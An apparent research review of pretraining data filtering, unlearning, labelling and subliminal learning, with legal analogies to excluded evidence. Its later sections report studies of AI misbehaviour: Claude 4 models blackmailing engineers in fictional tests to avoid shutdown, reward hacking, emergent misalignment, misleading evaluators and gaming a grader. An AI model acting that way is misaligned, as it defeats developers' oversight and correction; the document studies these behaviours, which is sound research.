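The filtered models did about as well as guessing without seeing the answer options, but with the options their lead over guessing was at least half the unfiltered model's. Some of that lead may be test-taking skill, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of this test. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but weaker clues could remain. General ability changed by less than two points, with both gains and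 losses.

Models trained on filtered data could still use the missing facts when given them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant summary was in the context. This weakens the filter as a safeguard, but it also means that a developer who has removed too much can supply the relevant passage when the model needs it.

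Chen and colleagues report a smaller effect from Anthropic's filter, which reduced a model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. That drop is a third of the margin by which the model had beaten guessing. At the chosen threshold, the model's score did not fall significantly on any test of harmless ability. The model had little hazardous knowledge to lose, so the study is better evidence of how filtering affects harmless abilities than of how well it would work on a model with dangerous abilities.

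### Filtering and model size

The experiments of 2026 mostly found that a few missed documents were not enough to defeat a filter, even though a larger model learns more from each document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Removing only the words and phrases had a far larger effect, equivalent to cutting the computation to less than a seven-thousandth.

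Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that as models grew, up to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects but stayed small on everything else.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in models that read protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the unfiltered model's predictions for viral proteins by 0.196 on a correlation scale, but the filtered model's by only 0.071. For other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. The gap on viral proteins grew because the unfiltered model improved more,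 not because the filtered one got worse. Most of the loss from filtering came from one family of viruses, and for some others filtering made almost no difference.

None of these models is nearly as large as the leading commercial ones, and companies publish little about their own filters. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had filtered hazardous biological material from the data for its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the companies "don't really tell you anything" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

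### How a deleted fact can survive

The simplest way a model can still learn facts that were meant to be left out is from documents the filter misses. *DETER* (2026) points out that the model learns from hazardous documents that get past a filter in the ordinary way. These documents may not look like they are about the subject. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a model from 2019, picked up some French from short French phrases in English web pages, which a filter that removes French documents would have kept.

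A model can also learn much of a skill from related material. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on games in which no king was ever in check (under attack). When these models were shown the first check in new games, they ranked the player's actual move highest among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, barely below the 68% to 71% for models with normal training.

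That comparison includes only legal replies, so it doesn't show what the models had missed. Marosi and Antal also trained models that read games with checks but were never trained to predict the replies to those checks. One of these models gave about half of its probability to illegal moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a model with normal training. These models had learned from ordinary games what a good move looks like, but not that a check limits which moves are legal.

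Arbitrary conventions are harder to work out from related material. In a written notation for molecules, a digit marks the place where a ring of atoms closes. A model that had never been trained to predict this digit gave the correct one a probability of 0.04%. The probability rose to 36% after just two training steps with the digits restored.

A model can also piece a fact together from hints. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained models on data that never stated a fact but depended on it. In one task, the models were trained only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and could afterwards identify the city as Paris. They did this without writing out any reasoning, and training sometimes worked when putting the same examples in the prompt did not. A predictive model can similarly infer a person's race from their neighbourhood, but here the hints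 can be spread across many documents that each reveal little.

This worked under favourable conditions, in which the researchers gave pretrained models further training on many examples that all pointed to the same hidden fact. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability grows as models improve. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extended this work by studying how models explain new examples using facts stated in earlier training data. These experiments do not test whether a model could reconstruct a complicated hazardous procedure from hints scattered across the web.

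### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Sometimes a model learns something from data in which a reader could find no hint of it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that refers to cats, then train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before the training.

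In the standard experiment, teacher and student start as copies of the same model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models, but that later researchers did so with ordinary language instead of numbers.

The effect is also inconsistent. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight new tasks, but when the task was writing summaries, a liking for whales transferred nearly every time and a liking for giraffes never did. It cites earlier work showing that the training and test prompts must share some context. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased texts faithfully, and only two of five animal preferences transferred strongly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) found that a preference learned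 from numbers can also change which animals appear in generated pictures.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. If so, the effect may not occur in pretraining, where developers train the whole model.

In these experiments, models pass on preferences, mostly for animals, so the results are poor evidence that a deleted fact would return in this way. They are more relevant to AI judges. Suppose a developer trains a judge on another model's gradings, after deleting every passage that shows that model's bias. If the two models started as copies of the same model, the judge might still acquire the bias, and nobody could tell why from reading the gradings.

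### Can a model recognise a danger it has never read about?

The evidence only partly supports a common objection to filtering, that a model needs to understand a danger to recognise it.

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with individual medical words and phrases filtered out of its data refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They suggest that a filtered model can easily learn to refuse a whole subject because it only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text.

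Models trained without certain facts have more trouble telling unfamiliar topics apart than recognizing that a topic is unfamiliar. The filtered models' internal signals were almost as useful as the unfiltered model's for separating medical text from other text, but much worse for separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to train it to refuse only the dangerous ones.

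The filtered models that hadn't been trained to refuse didn't admit ignorance. One told a user that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". An AI judge with the same gap might rule on a medical claim as readily as on any other subject.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, tested the objection more directly. They trained a model to refuse hazardous biology questions unless a special marker was present, in which case it was trained to answer. They varied the share of correct answers in that training from 30% to 100%. Models that ended up with more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at telling hazardous questions from harmless ones about viruses when deciding what to refuse (a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs). But the models with less knowledge had also been trained to give more false answers, which could itself have harmed their judgment. All the models had also read the hazardous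 material, so the experiment did not test the effect of filtering it out.

None of these experiments asked a filtered model to judge whether someone else's text was dangerous, as an AI judge screening other models' answers must. It is reasonable to expect such a judge to have a blind spot, but this hasn't been tested. Filtering out toxic text or accounts of AI misbehaviour raises a separate problem. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that bad behaviour, unlike technical knowledge, doesn't depend on a small set of documents, so removing such text may not prevent it.

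There is better evidence that filtering out hazardous knowledge also removes closely related harmless knowledge, though the loss is usually small. When Rathi and Radford removed medical words and phrases, scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage in chemistry and biology. The material that O'Brien and colleagues removed included a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. Losing a few papers like that would hardly change a model's score on a general test with a few questions on each subject, but a doctor using the model might notice the gap.

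### Forgetting and refusing

After training a model, a developer can try to remove knowledge from it (unlearning) or train it to refuse questions about that knowledge. Both methods change the model itself, whereas telling it to disregard something changes only its context. Lee, Han and Yun compared unlearning with refusal training on a 14-billion-parameter model, using multiple-choice questions and counting refusals as wrong answers.

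| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Harmless questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Training to refuse | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning, by the best of the methods tested | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Training to refuse, and to answer after a marker | 17.9% | 74.2% |

After ordinary refusal training, the model refused not only hazardous questions but also 97 of 166 harmless questions about viruses. The model that had also learned the answers refused 33 of the harmless questions. The marker method leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model, so it suits only a company that never releases the model itself.

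A less visible fault of unlearning was that the model's wrong answers could still be dangerous. When the models had to write their own answers, the unlearned model almost never refused and got 91% of the hazardous questions wrong. At least one of three AI judges still found usable hazardous detail in 14% of its responses, twice the figure for the marker method.

Filtering appears to remove less harmless knowledge than either of the other two methods, though no experiment here compares all three on the same model. Its effects also last longer. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with "circuit breaking", which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The two worked about equally well at first, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the circuit breaking, while it did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. But circuit breaking stopped models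 from using hazardous passages supplied in their context, which filtering could not do. No combination of the two withstood an attacker who both retrained the model on hazardous text and supplied such passages.

Unlearning is fragile, and Marosi and Antal's experiments with chess models suggest that this is because the removed skill is still in the model. They used unlearning to remove the skill of answering checks from some models. Some of these models recovered most of the skill within 12 steps of training that included no practice in answering checks. When that practice was restored to the training data, models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had once had it.

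Filtering facts out of training data is cheap to undo for anyone who has both the model and the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's knowledge of viral proteins with at most about $80 of computing, and estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the data may be the real obstacle, since the hazard-related papers and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to assemble. Training a model *against* a subject during pretraining may work better. In *DETER*, whose models had up to about a billion parameters, undoing this training took roughly 20 times as much medical text as undoing a filter, though that was still only 0.01% of the amount of text used in pretraining.

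Researchers disagree about whether a filter becomes easier to undo as models grow. Marosi and Antal found that the better a model was at everything else, the less data it needed to catch up on the missing skill. One model with 7 billion parameters had seen only 3% of the usual amount of code in the programming language Rust. When the code was restored, the model closed half of the gap with about 2% of the data it would have needed to learn from scratch. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training data to recover. In the protein models, however, that share grew with size.

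## Does an AI that has seen no bad conduct judge it better or worse?

Developers also filter training data to shape how a model behaves, for example by removing abuse or stories in which AI systems turn on people. Some expect this to work because a model imitates what it reads. Others object that a model may not recognise bad conduct it has never read about, and so may not avoid it. Critics of filtering out hazardous facts make a similar argument. Both sides may be partly right, because recognising an insult and refraining from one are different abilities, and a filter could weaken the first while strengthening the second.

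### Toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues filtered toxic text (roughly, hateful or abusive language) out of the Pile, a large text collection, and trained a model on the rest. Removing 9% of the data lowered the model's toxicity score from 88.9 to 83.3 when it continued toxic prompts, and from 44.4 to 39.9 when it continued harmless ones. Its scores for identifying toxic text also fell, but only by about 1% on average across four tests.

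That is a good trade-off for a chatbot. An AI judge that moderates comments benefits less, though the 1% loss is still small. Its whole job is to recognise abuse, and because it answers with a verdict, it has few chances to be abusive itself.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The more 4chan a model had read, the better it identified toxic text. It also tended to write more of it, but its toxicity was easier to reduce afterwards. These are the toxicity scores on one set of prompts, from 0 to 100:

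| Step taken after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Further training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means pushing a model's internal signals away from toxicity while it writes. To explain why it worked better on the models that had read 4chan, Li and colleagues start from the idea that a model represents each concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

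E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is an arrow of length 1 pointing in the concept's direction. An entanglement of 0 means the arrow is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as one of them. Suppose the arrows for toxicity and human anatomy overlap by 0.8. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity then also pushes it 8 units away from anatomy, which it may need to answer a medical question. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is only 3 units.

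In a tiny model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of them reduced the difference. Li and colleagues infer that filtering toxic text out of the training data similarly leaves a model with too few examples to give toxicity a direction of its own. Their evidence from the larger models is less direct. A simple classifier that used a model's internal signals was about one percentage point better on average at telling toxic text from harmless text when the model's training data included 4chan.

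The benefit has limits. Steered models became more toxic again once 4chan exceeded 10% of the training data, though that figure comes from small models with only two training runs per mixture. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the model whose training data included 4chan. But results from further training on pairs of answers suggest that the benefit does not depend on steering. A developer who releases a model straight after pretraining therefore has more reason to filter its data than one who will train it further, as companies usually do with chatbots.

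### Whose writing a word list removes

The clean web text in that experiment came from C4, a collection filtered by a crude rule that discarded any page containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without this rule to see what it had removed.

The list removed 42% of the documents that a classifier identified as African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only about 6% of those in English associated with white Americans. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The classifier was trained on tweets, so it may often have misclassified individual web pages, but the differences are large.

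Dodge and colleagues measured a gap in the data, which could easily become a blind spot in a model. A model trained on few everyday examples of a dialect has less chance to learn which of its expressions are friendly, so a judge built on that model might repeatedly flag harmless comments from the people who use the dialect. An average score for toxicity recognition, like the one that fell by 1%, could hide these errors because that group may have written only a few of the test comments.

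### Stories about misbehaving AI

Language models are trained on many texts about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. Some researchers suspect that a model told to act as an AI assistant bases its behavior partly on this material. They call the result self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what developers and users want.

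Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models the same size as those O'Brien and colleagues had used in their work on hazardous biology. They trained some models on ordinary web text and others on text filtered with a word list to remove most discussion of AI, which cut 9.3% of the pretraining documents. For other models, they added invented documents in which an AI faced a difficult choice and behaved either well or badly. These made up about 1% of the total.

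The test consisted of 4,174 two-choice questions. In one question, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, while misleading evaluators, to its own values. Most of the questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and Tice and colleagues based their invented documents on these questions. They wrote no documents for the rest, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer.

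| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Textbook questions, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 31% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 23% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 15% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 7% |
| Text about AI removed, good examples added | 4% | 4% | 6% |

The later training taught the models to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. For the last column, the prompt also described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

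Filtering reduced misaligned choices, but this doesn't show that stories of bad AI caused them. The word list also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, such as a news report on a public meeting about military ethics. The filtered model may have behaved differently because it was trained on so little text about AI of any kind. On a personality test, it gave more manipulative and callous answers than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and was answering closer to chance.

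Adding bad examples tests the hypothesis more directly, and the results are mixed. When a model read bad examples throughout pretraining, its misaligned choices rose by six percentage points on the article questions and did not rise on the textbook questions. After later training, it did better than the model trained on ordinary text, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that familiarity with bad material can make later training more effective. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate of misaligned choices on the textbook questions rose to between 60% and 68%, and it was still 38% after later training. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference, and each result comes from a single training run.

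Good examples worked much better than filtering, and once a model had them, filtering added little. The comparison somewhat favors the good examples, because the researchers wrote about 2,800 good documents for every article question. The textbook questions were new to the models but very similar in kind to the article questions. More general good examples, such as old novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, improved the model far less than documents about the specific dilemmas.

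Many of the good examples also described an AI that considered the misaligned option and then rejected it. The model that read them had therefore learned a great deal about what misconduct involves and why an AI might be tempted, while the filtered model had read almost nothing about either.

To check their questions, Tice and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to answer as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and it chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time. When asked to pick what a misaligned AI would choose, it picked that option 99% of the time. A model can therefore identify bad conduct without choosing it. Giving the filtered model both instructions would show whether removing text about AI had damaged its ability to recognise misconduct as well as changing its own choices.

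### What survives later training

Tice and colleagues also gave their finished models more training on harmless programming and quiz questions. An earlier summary of the project reported that such training made models drift back towards their earlier behaviour, but the February 2026 paper found no such drift. However, training on bad medical advice, reckless financial tips or dangerous sports recommendations made all the main models broadly misaligned, a known effect called emergent misalignment. Neither filtering nor good examples consistently protected against it.

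OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a partial replication from March 2026. The researchers trained copies of a model about the size of the commercial reasoning model o4-mini on 230,000 of either the good or the bad documents. They then trained the copies to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, models trained on the good documents still gave better answers than those trained on the bad ones, though by a smaller margin. In more realistic conversations, the two groups behaved similarly, and at least as well as a model trained on neither set. On tasks where the model acted on its own, the documents made no significant difference overall.

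So what a model reads about AI may matter less the less the test resembles that material. But OpenAI did not remove any text about AI, so the replication provides little evidence about filtering.

Anthropic has reported better results from adding good examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. They think the models' safety training had not covered such situations, so the models relied on what they had learned about AI from sources such as science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave it a different name, as one would expect if its safety training were tied to the character of Claude. The researchers left the science fiction in the training data and cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents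 about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories about admirable AIs. Unlike the rewritten novels, these stories followed the principles the researchers wanted the model to learn.

Such gains may be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on documents about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the crew that the charter required was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed it 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when 164 of the examples instead favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model still recited and endorsed the charter when asked, so questioning it would not have revealed the change.

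AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* objects more broadly that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values compared with later training. It points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it learned to be, not like the Terminator. This fairly describes ordinary conversations, but the blackmail scenarios suggest that pretraining can affect behavior in situations that later training didn't cover.

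### Keeping the material and labelling it

A developer who wants a model to know about bad conduct without copying it can keep examples of it in the training data and label them. In conditional pretraining, which Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested in 2023, a marker before each passage shows whether it is good or bad. The model learns to predict both kinds. When people use the model, the developer puts the "good" marker before its answer.

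Li and colleagues compared their approach with two versions of this idea by Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues. One attached a numerical toxicity score to each text, and the other attached a sentence saying whether the text was toxic. On the prompts in the table above, labelling reduced toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 with scores and 19.0 with sentences. On a second set of prompts, it reduced toxicity only from 31.2 to 28.3 with scores and 30.1 with sentences. Weak steering of the model trained with 4chan data did better on both sets, but nobody steered the labelled models, so the comparison does not show that labels prepare a model less well for steering.

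*Safety Pretraining* (2025), by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, flags harmful text with a special marker and uses a language model to rewrite some of the material with an explanation of what was wrong with it. One version is a conversation in which a parent discusses the original ideas with a child and explains why some of them are sensitive. Rewriting keeps more information than deletion and, unlike a marker alone, gives the reason for the label.

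When evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, a judge can let the jury hear it and give a limiting instruction on how jurors may use it. The judge in Old Chief's trial gave one about the earlier conviction. Labeling a piece of abuse is similarly meant to let a model learn what abuse looks like without imitating it in its own writing.

Labelling bad conduct in training data is less like instructing a juror than it first appears. A juror must make an effort to resist a tempting inference from evidence they have already heard, whereas a label is present while the model is learning and can change what it learns. Labels also discourage imitation rather than the kind of inference that worries courts. Labelling abuse might stop a model from writing insults, but it would not stop an AI judge from concluding that a person with a criminal record must be guilty.

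*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that where the label appears also matters. It studied reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by cheating instead of solving the problem. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned in unrelated ways. Jose and Stastny prevented this by adding a sentence to the training prompt that described the cheating as acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but its scores on tests of wider misconduct were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

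They then tried to convey the same message beforehand, through 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that had received neither the documents nor the sentence. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, against 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the other model. Teaching a general lesson in advance therefore did not replace labelling the conduct itself. The label may not always work either. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Satvik Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from it in other models.

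Unlike a limiting instruction, a label that teaches a model when to behave badly may also let anyone who can type it bring the bad behaviour back. Researchers have tried tying the behaviour to an invented word that ordinary text never contains. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), Kyle O'Brien, Edward James Young and colleagues trained a large model on documents describing AIs that misbehave in a "quarantine" mode and behave well otherwise. Young reports that this made misalignment spread selectively. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) deletes the invented word from the model before release, so that users cannot type it.

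Deleting the marker does not correct wrong labels. If an automatic labeller made the same mistakes as C4's word list, a model would still read plenty of African American English, but much of it would be marked as toxic. For an AI judge, that could be worse than the gap left by deleting the text, because the judge would have learned the prejudice directly.

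## Can withholding information improve how people and AI systems behave?

When courts exclude evidence for policy reasons, they accept some wrong verdicts in exchange for better conduct outside the courtroom. If people know that a court will not use certain evidence against them, they have less reason to avoid creating it. With AI systems, the more common worry is that a model will tailor its work to its grader, so developers may want to hide information about the grader from the model.

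### Repairs, settlements, privilege and searches

Suppose a visitor falls on a dark staircase and the owner then installs a light. The light is some evidence that the staircase was unsafe, but Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops the visitor from using it to prove negligence. Without the rule, an owner might leave the stairs dark until the lawsuit ended, and someone else might fall. The light is also fairly weak evidence, because careful owners make improvements after unavoidable accidents too.

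The main objection is that owners already have a good reason to make repairs, since the next visitor who fell would have a much stronger case. California's Supreme Court applied this reasoning to manufacturers in 1974, arguing that a company that sells thousands of vehicles was unlikely to risk more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep evidence out of one trial. If people would make the repairs anyway, the rule makes verdicts less accurate without any benefit.

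Rule 408 protects frank negotiation by keeping settlement offers from being used to prove or disprove a claim. Critics can again reply that both sides already want to avoid the cost of a trial. But the rule may also discourage extreme demands. In the experiment by Wistrich and colleagues, settlement demands pulled judges' awards up or down. If demands were admissible, a plaintiff would have a reason to name a huge figure for the court to hear, even if it made a settlement less likely.

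Lawyer-client privilege lets people tell their lawyers the truth. Bentham objected that it mostly helps the guilty, because an innocent client has little to fear from disclosure. One reply is that courts lose less evidence to the privilege than it seems. For example, a consultant who admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for a producer's credit might have kept quiet if he had thought the other side could use his words.

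That reply doesn't work for unlawful searches, because the drugs are in the car whether or not the police have a warrant. Federal courts have excluded evidence from such searches since 1914, and the Supreme Court extended the rule to the states in 1961. The aim is to remove the reward for searching illegally. Judge Benjamin Cardozo made the classic objection, that "the criminal is to go free because the constable has blundered".

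The Supreme Court now limits the rule to cases where the benefit of deterring police misconduct outweighs the harm of excluding evidence. In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), Justice Antonin Scalia called exclusion "our last resort, not our first impulse". Courts usually admit evidence if officers relied in good faith on a faulty warrant, since excluding it would do little to change how officers behave. But they often exclude evidence that the police found indirectly through an illegal search. If an illegal search turned up an address book that led to a witness, excluding only the book would let the police keep most of what they gained from the search.

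All these rules work only if courts commit to them in advance. By the time of the trial, the owner has fixed the stairs and the police have searched the car. Admitting the evidence can't change that, and it would often make the verdict more accurate. A judge who decided case by case would therefore be tempted to admit it, and people who expected this would behave as if there were no rule.

### Character evidence and deterrence

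In *Character Evidence and the Object of Trial* (2001), the law professor Chris Sanchirico defended the ban on character evidence without assuming that jurors give such evidence too much weight. Trials are also meant to discourage wrongdoing, and the threat of punishment does this only if committing a crime makes punishment more likely. According to the summary in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012), Sanchirico argued that courts should preferably base punishment on evidence that a potential wrongdoer can affect through his actions. For example, a man can avoid leaving fingerprints at a burglary by not committing it, but he can't change his past convictions.

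Suppose a man has a criminal record, and the police will suspect him of the next local burglary whether or not he commits it. If he does, the evidence besides his record will be strong 50% of the time, moderate 30% and weak 20%. If he doesn't, those figures are 5%, 15% and 80%. The deterrent is how much committing the burglary raises his chance of conviction.

| Evidence on which jurors will convict him | Convicted if he did it | Convicted if he didn't | Deterrent |
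|---|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| Strong or moderate | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Any | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

If jurors will convict him on any evidence, the threat of conviction gives him no reason not to commit the burglary. This could happen even if they weighed his record perfectly. Weak evidence is four times as common when he is innocent as when he is guilty. If jurors convict when the probability of guilt is above 0.75, as in the earlier worked example, they will convict on weak evidence whenever his record and the suspicion against him already put the odds of guilt above 12 to 1. Over 92% of their verdicts would be correct, but the prospect of conviction would no longer deter him.

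The middle row is a problem for Sanchirico's argument. If hearing about the record makes jurors willing to convict on moderate as well as strong evidence, the deterrent rises from 45 points to 60, though more innocent men go to prison. With these numbers, deterrence supports the ban only if jurors would otherwise rely so heavily on the record that the new evidence would hardly matter.

Lester and colleagues add that the argument suits mandatory rules better than Rule 403, because a potential wrongdoer must be able to predict what a court will exclude. The ban on character evidence is formally mandatory, but its exceptions make it hard to predict what courts will exclude. Oliver's *Bill Cosby, the Lustful Disposition Exception, and the Doctrine of Chances* describes how courts have stretched one exception to admit earlier sexual offences.

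### How hard jurors work

Excluding evidence can also change what jurors do. Schauer pointed out that the hearsay rule pushes lawyers to find better witnesses. Lester and colleagues argue that exclusion can similarly push jurors to work through better evidence. Their argument is based on accuracy, but it doesn't assume that jurors reason badly.

In their example, a juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. Before seeing any evidence, the juror thinks every speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. An easy piece of evidence shows whether the speed was below 20, and a hard one shows whether it was between 10 and 50. The juror loses 100 for a wrong verdict, 5 for studying the easy evidence, and 35 for studying the hard evidence.

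| What the juror studies | Wrong verdicts | Expected cost of errors | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Easy evidence | 30% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Hard evidence | 10% | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Both | 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The juror minimizes total cost by studying only the easy evidence, and gets 30% of verdicts wrong. If the judge excludes the easy evidence, the juror minimizes total cost by studying the hard evidence instead, and errors fall to 10%. This is consistent with Good's theorem because the theorem assumes that information is free.

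Making the easy evidence less informative can also help. If it showed only whether the car was going slower than 10, the juror would study both pieces of evidence and always reach the right verdict.

But exclusion can easily increase errors. If the effort of studying the hard evidence were slightly above 40, a juror deprived of the easy evidence would study nothing, and errors would rise from 30% to 50%. The judge therefore has to know how much effort each piece of evidence takes and how much it would help. Lester and colleagues make the strong assumption that judges have a good sense of this before anyone has studied the evidence. They also prove that exclusion can't help when each piece of evidence makes the others more useful, provided that studying pieces together takes no more effort than studying them separately.

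### Data that people can manipulate

A court that excludes evidence of repairs ignores them completely when deciding whether the owner was negligent. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that when people can manipulate a source of data, it is often better to keep using it but give it less weight. One of the paper's examples is a search engine that ranks websites by a score based on their text. Website owners can raise their scores without improving their sites.

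Let q be a site's true quality and g its owner's ability to game the score. If the search engine gives the score a weight of w, the site's score becomes

score = q + w × g

because owners put more effort into gaming a score that matters more. The engine sets each site's rating to w times its score, plus a constant that corrects for the average amount of gaming. Suppose that q and g are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The average squared difference between rating and quality is then

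(1 − w)² + w⁴

The (1 − w)² term is the error from underusing real differences in quality, and the w⁴ term is the error from gaming.

| Weight on the score | Error from underusing quality | Error from gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Before the engine uses the score, nobody games it, so it matches quality exactly and the best weight appears to be 1. Once owners respond to that weight, half of the variation in scores comes from gaming, and the weight that best fits the new data is 0.5. When the engine adopts that weight, owners game less, and the best fit rises to 0.8. If the engine keeps adjusting, the weight settles at about 0.68, which is the best fit for the data produced under that weight.

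Yet the engine does better with a weight of 0.59. Because 0.68 is the best weight for the data the engine has, lowering it slightly hardly affects how well the engine uses those data, but it noticeably reduces gaming. The lower weight is hard to stick to because, at 0.59, the data are clean enough to justify a weight of 0.74. The engine then has a reason to raise the weight, just as a judge has a reason to admit evidence of a repair that has already happened.

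The gain in this example is modest because most of the improvement comes from allowing for gaming at all. Ignoring the score completely is as bad as taking it at face value, which counts against total exclusion when accuracy is the only aim. But Rule 407 also aims to avoid discouraging repairs. A building owner who avoids a repair to look innocent leaves people in danger, while a website owner who games a score only makes it less accurate.

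The result also depends on what the designer wants to know. An employer who cares how hard applicants will work to impress may learn more from a score that rewards this effort. In a competitive market, a bank that deliberately gives credit scores less weight may lose out to banks that use them fully, so Frankel and Kartik suggest the government may have to require the lower weight.

### A model that knows its grader

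AI models also learn to raise their scores. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often automated, scores a model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its users want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what users want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

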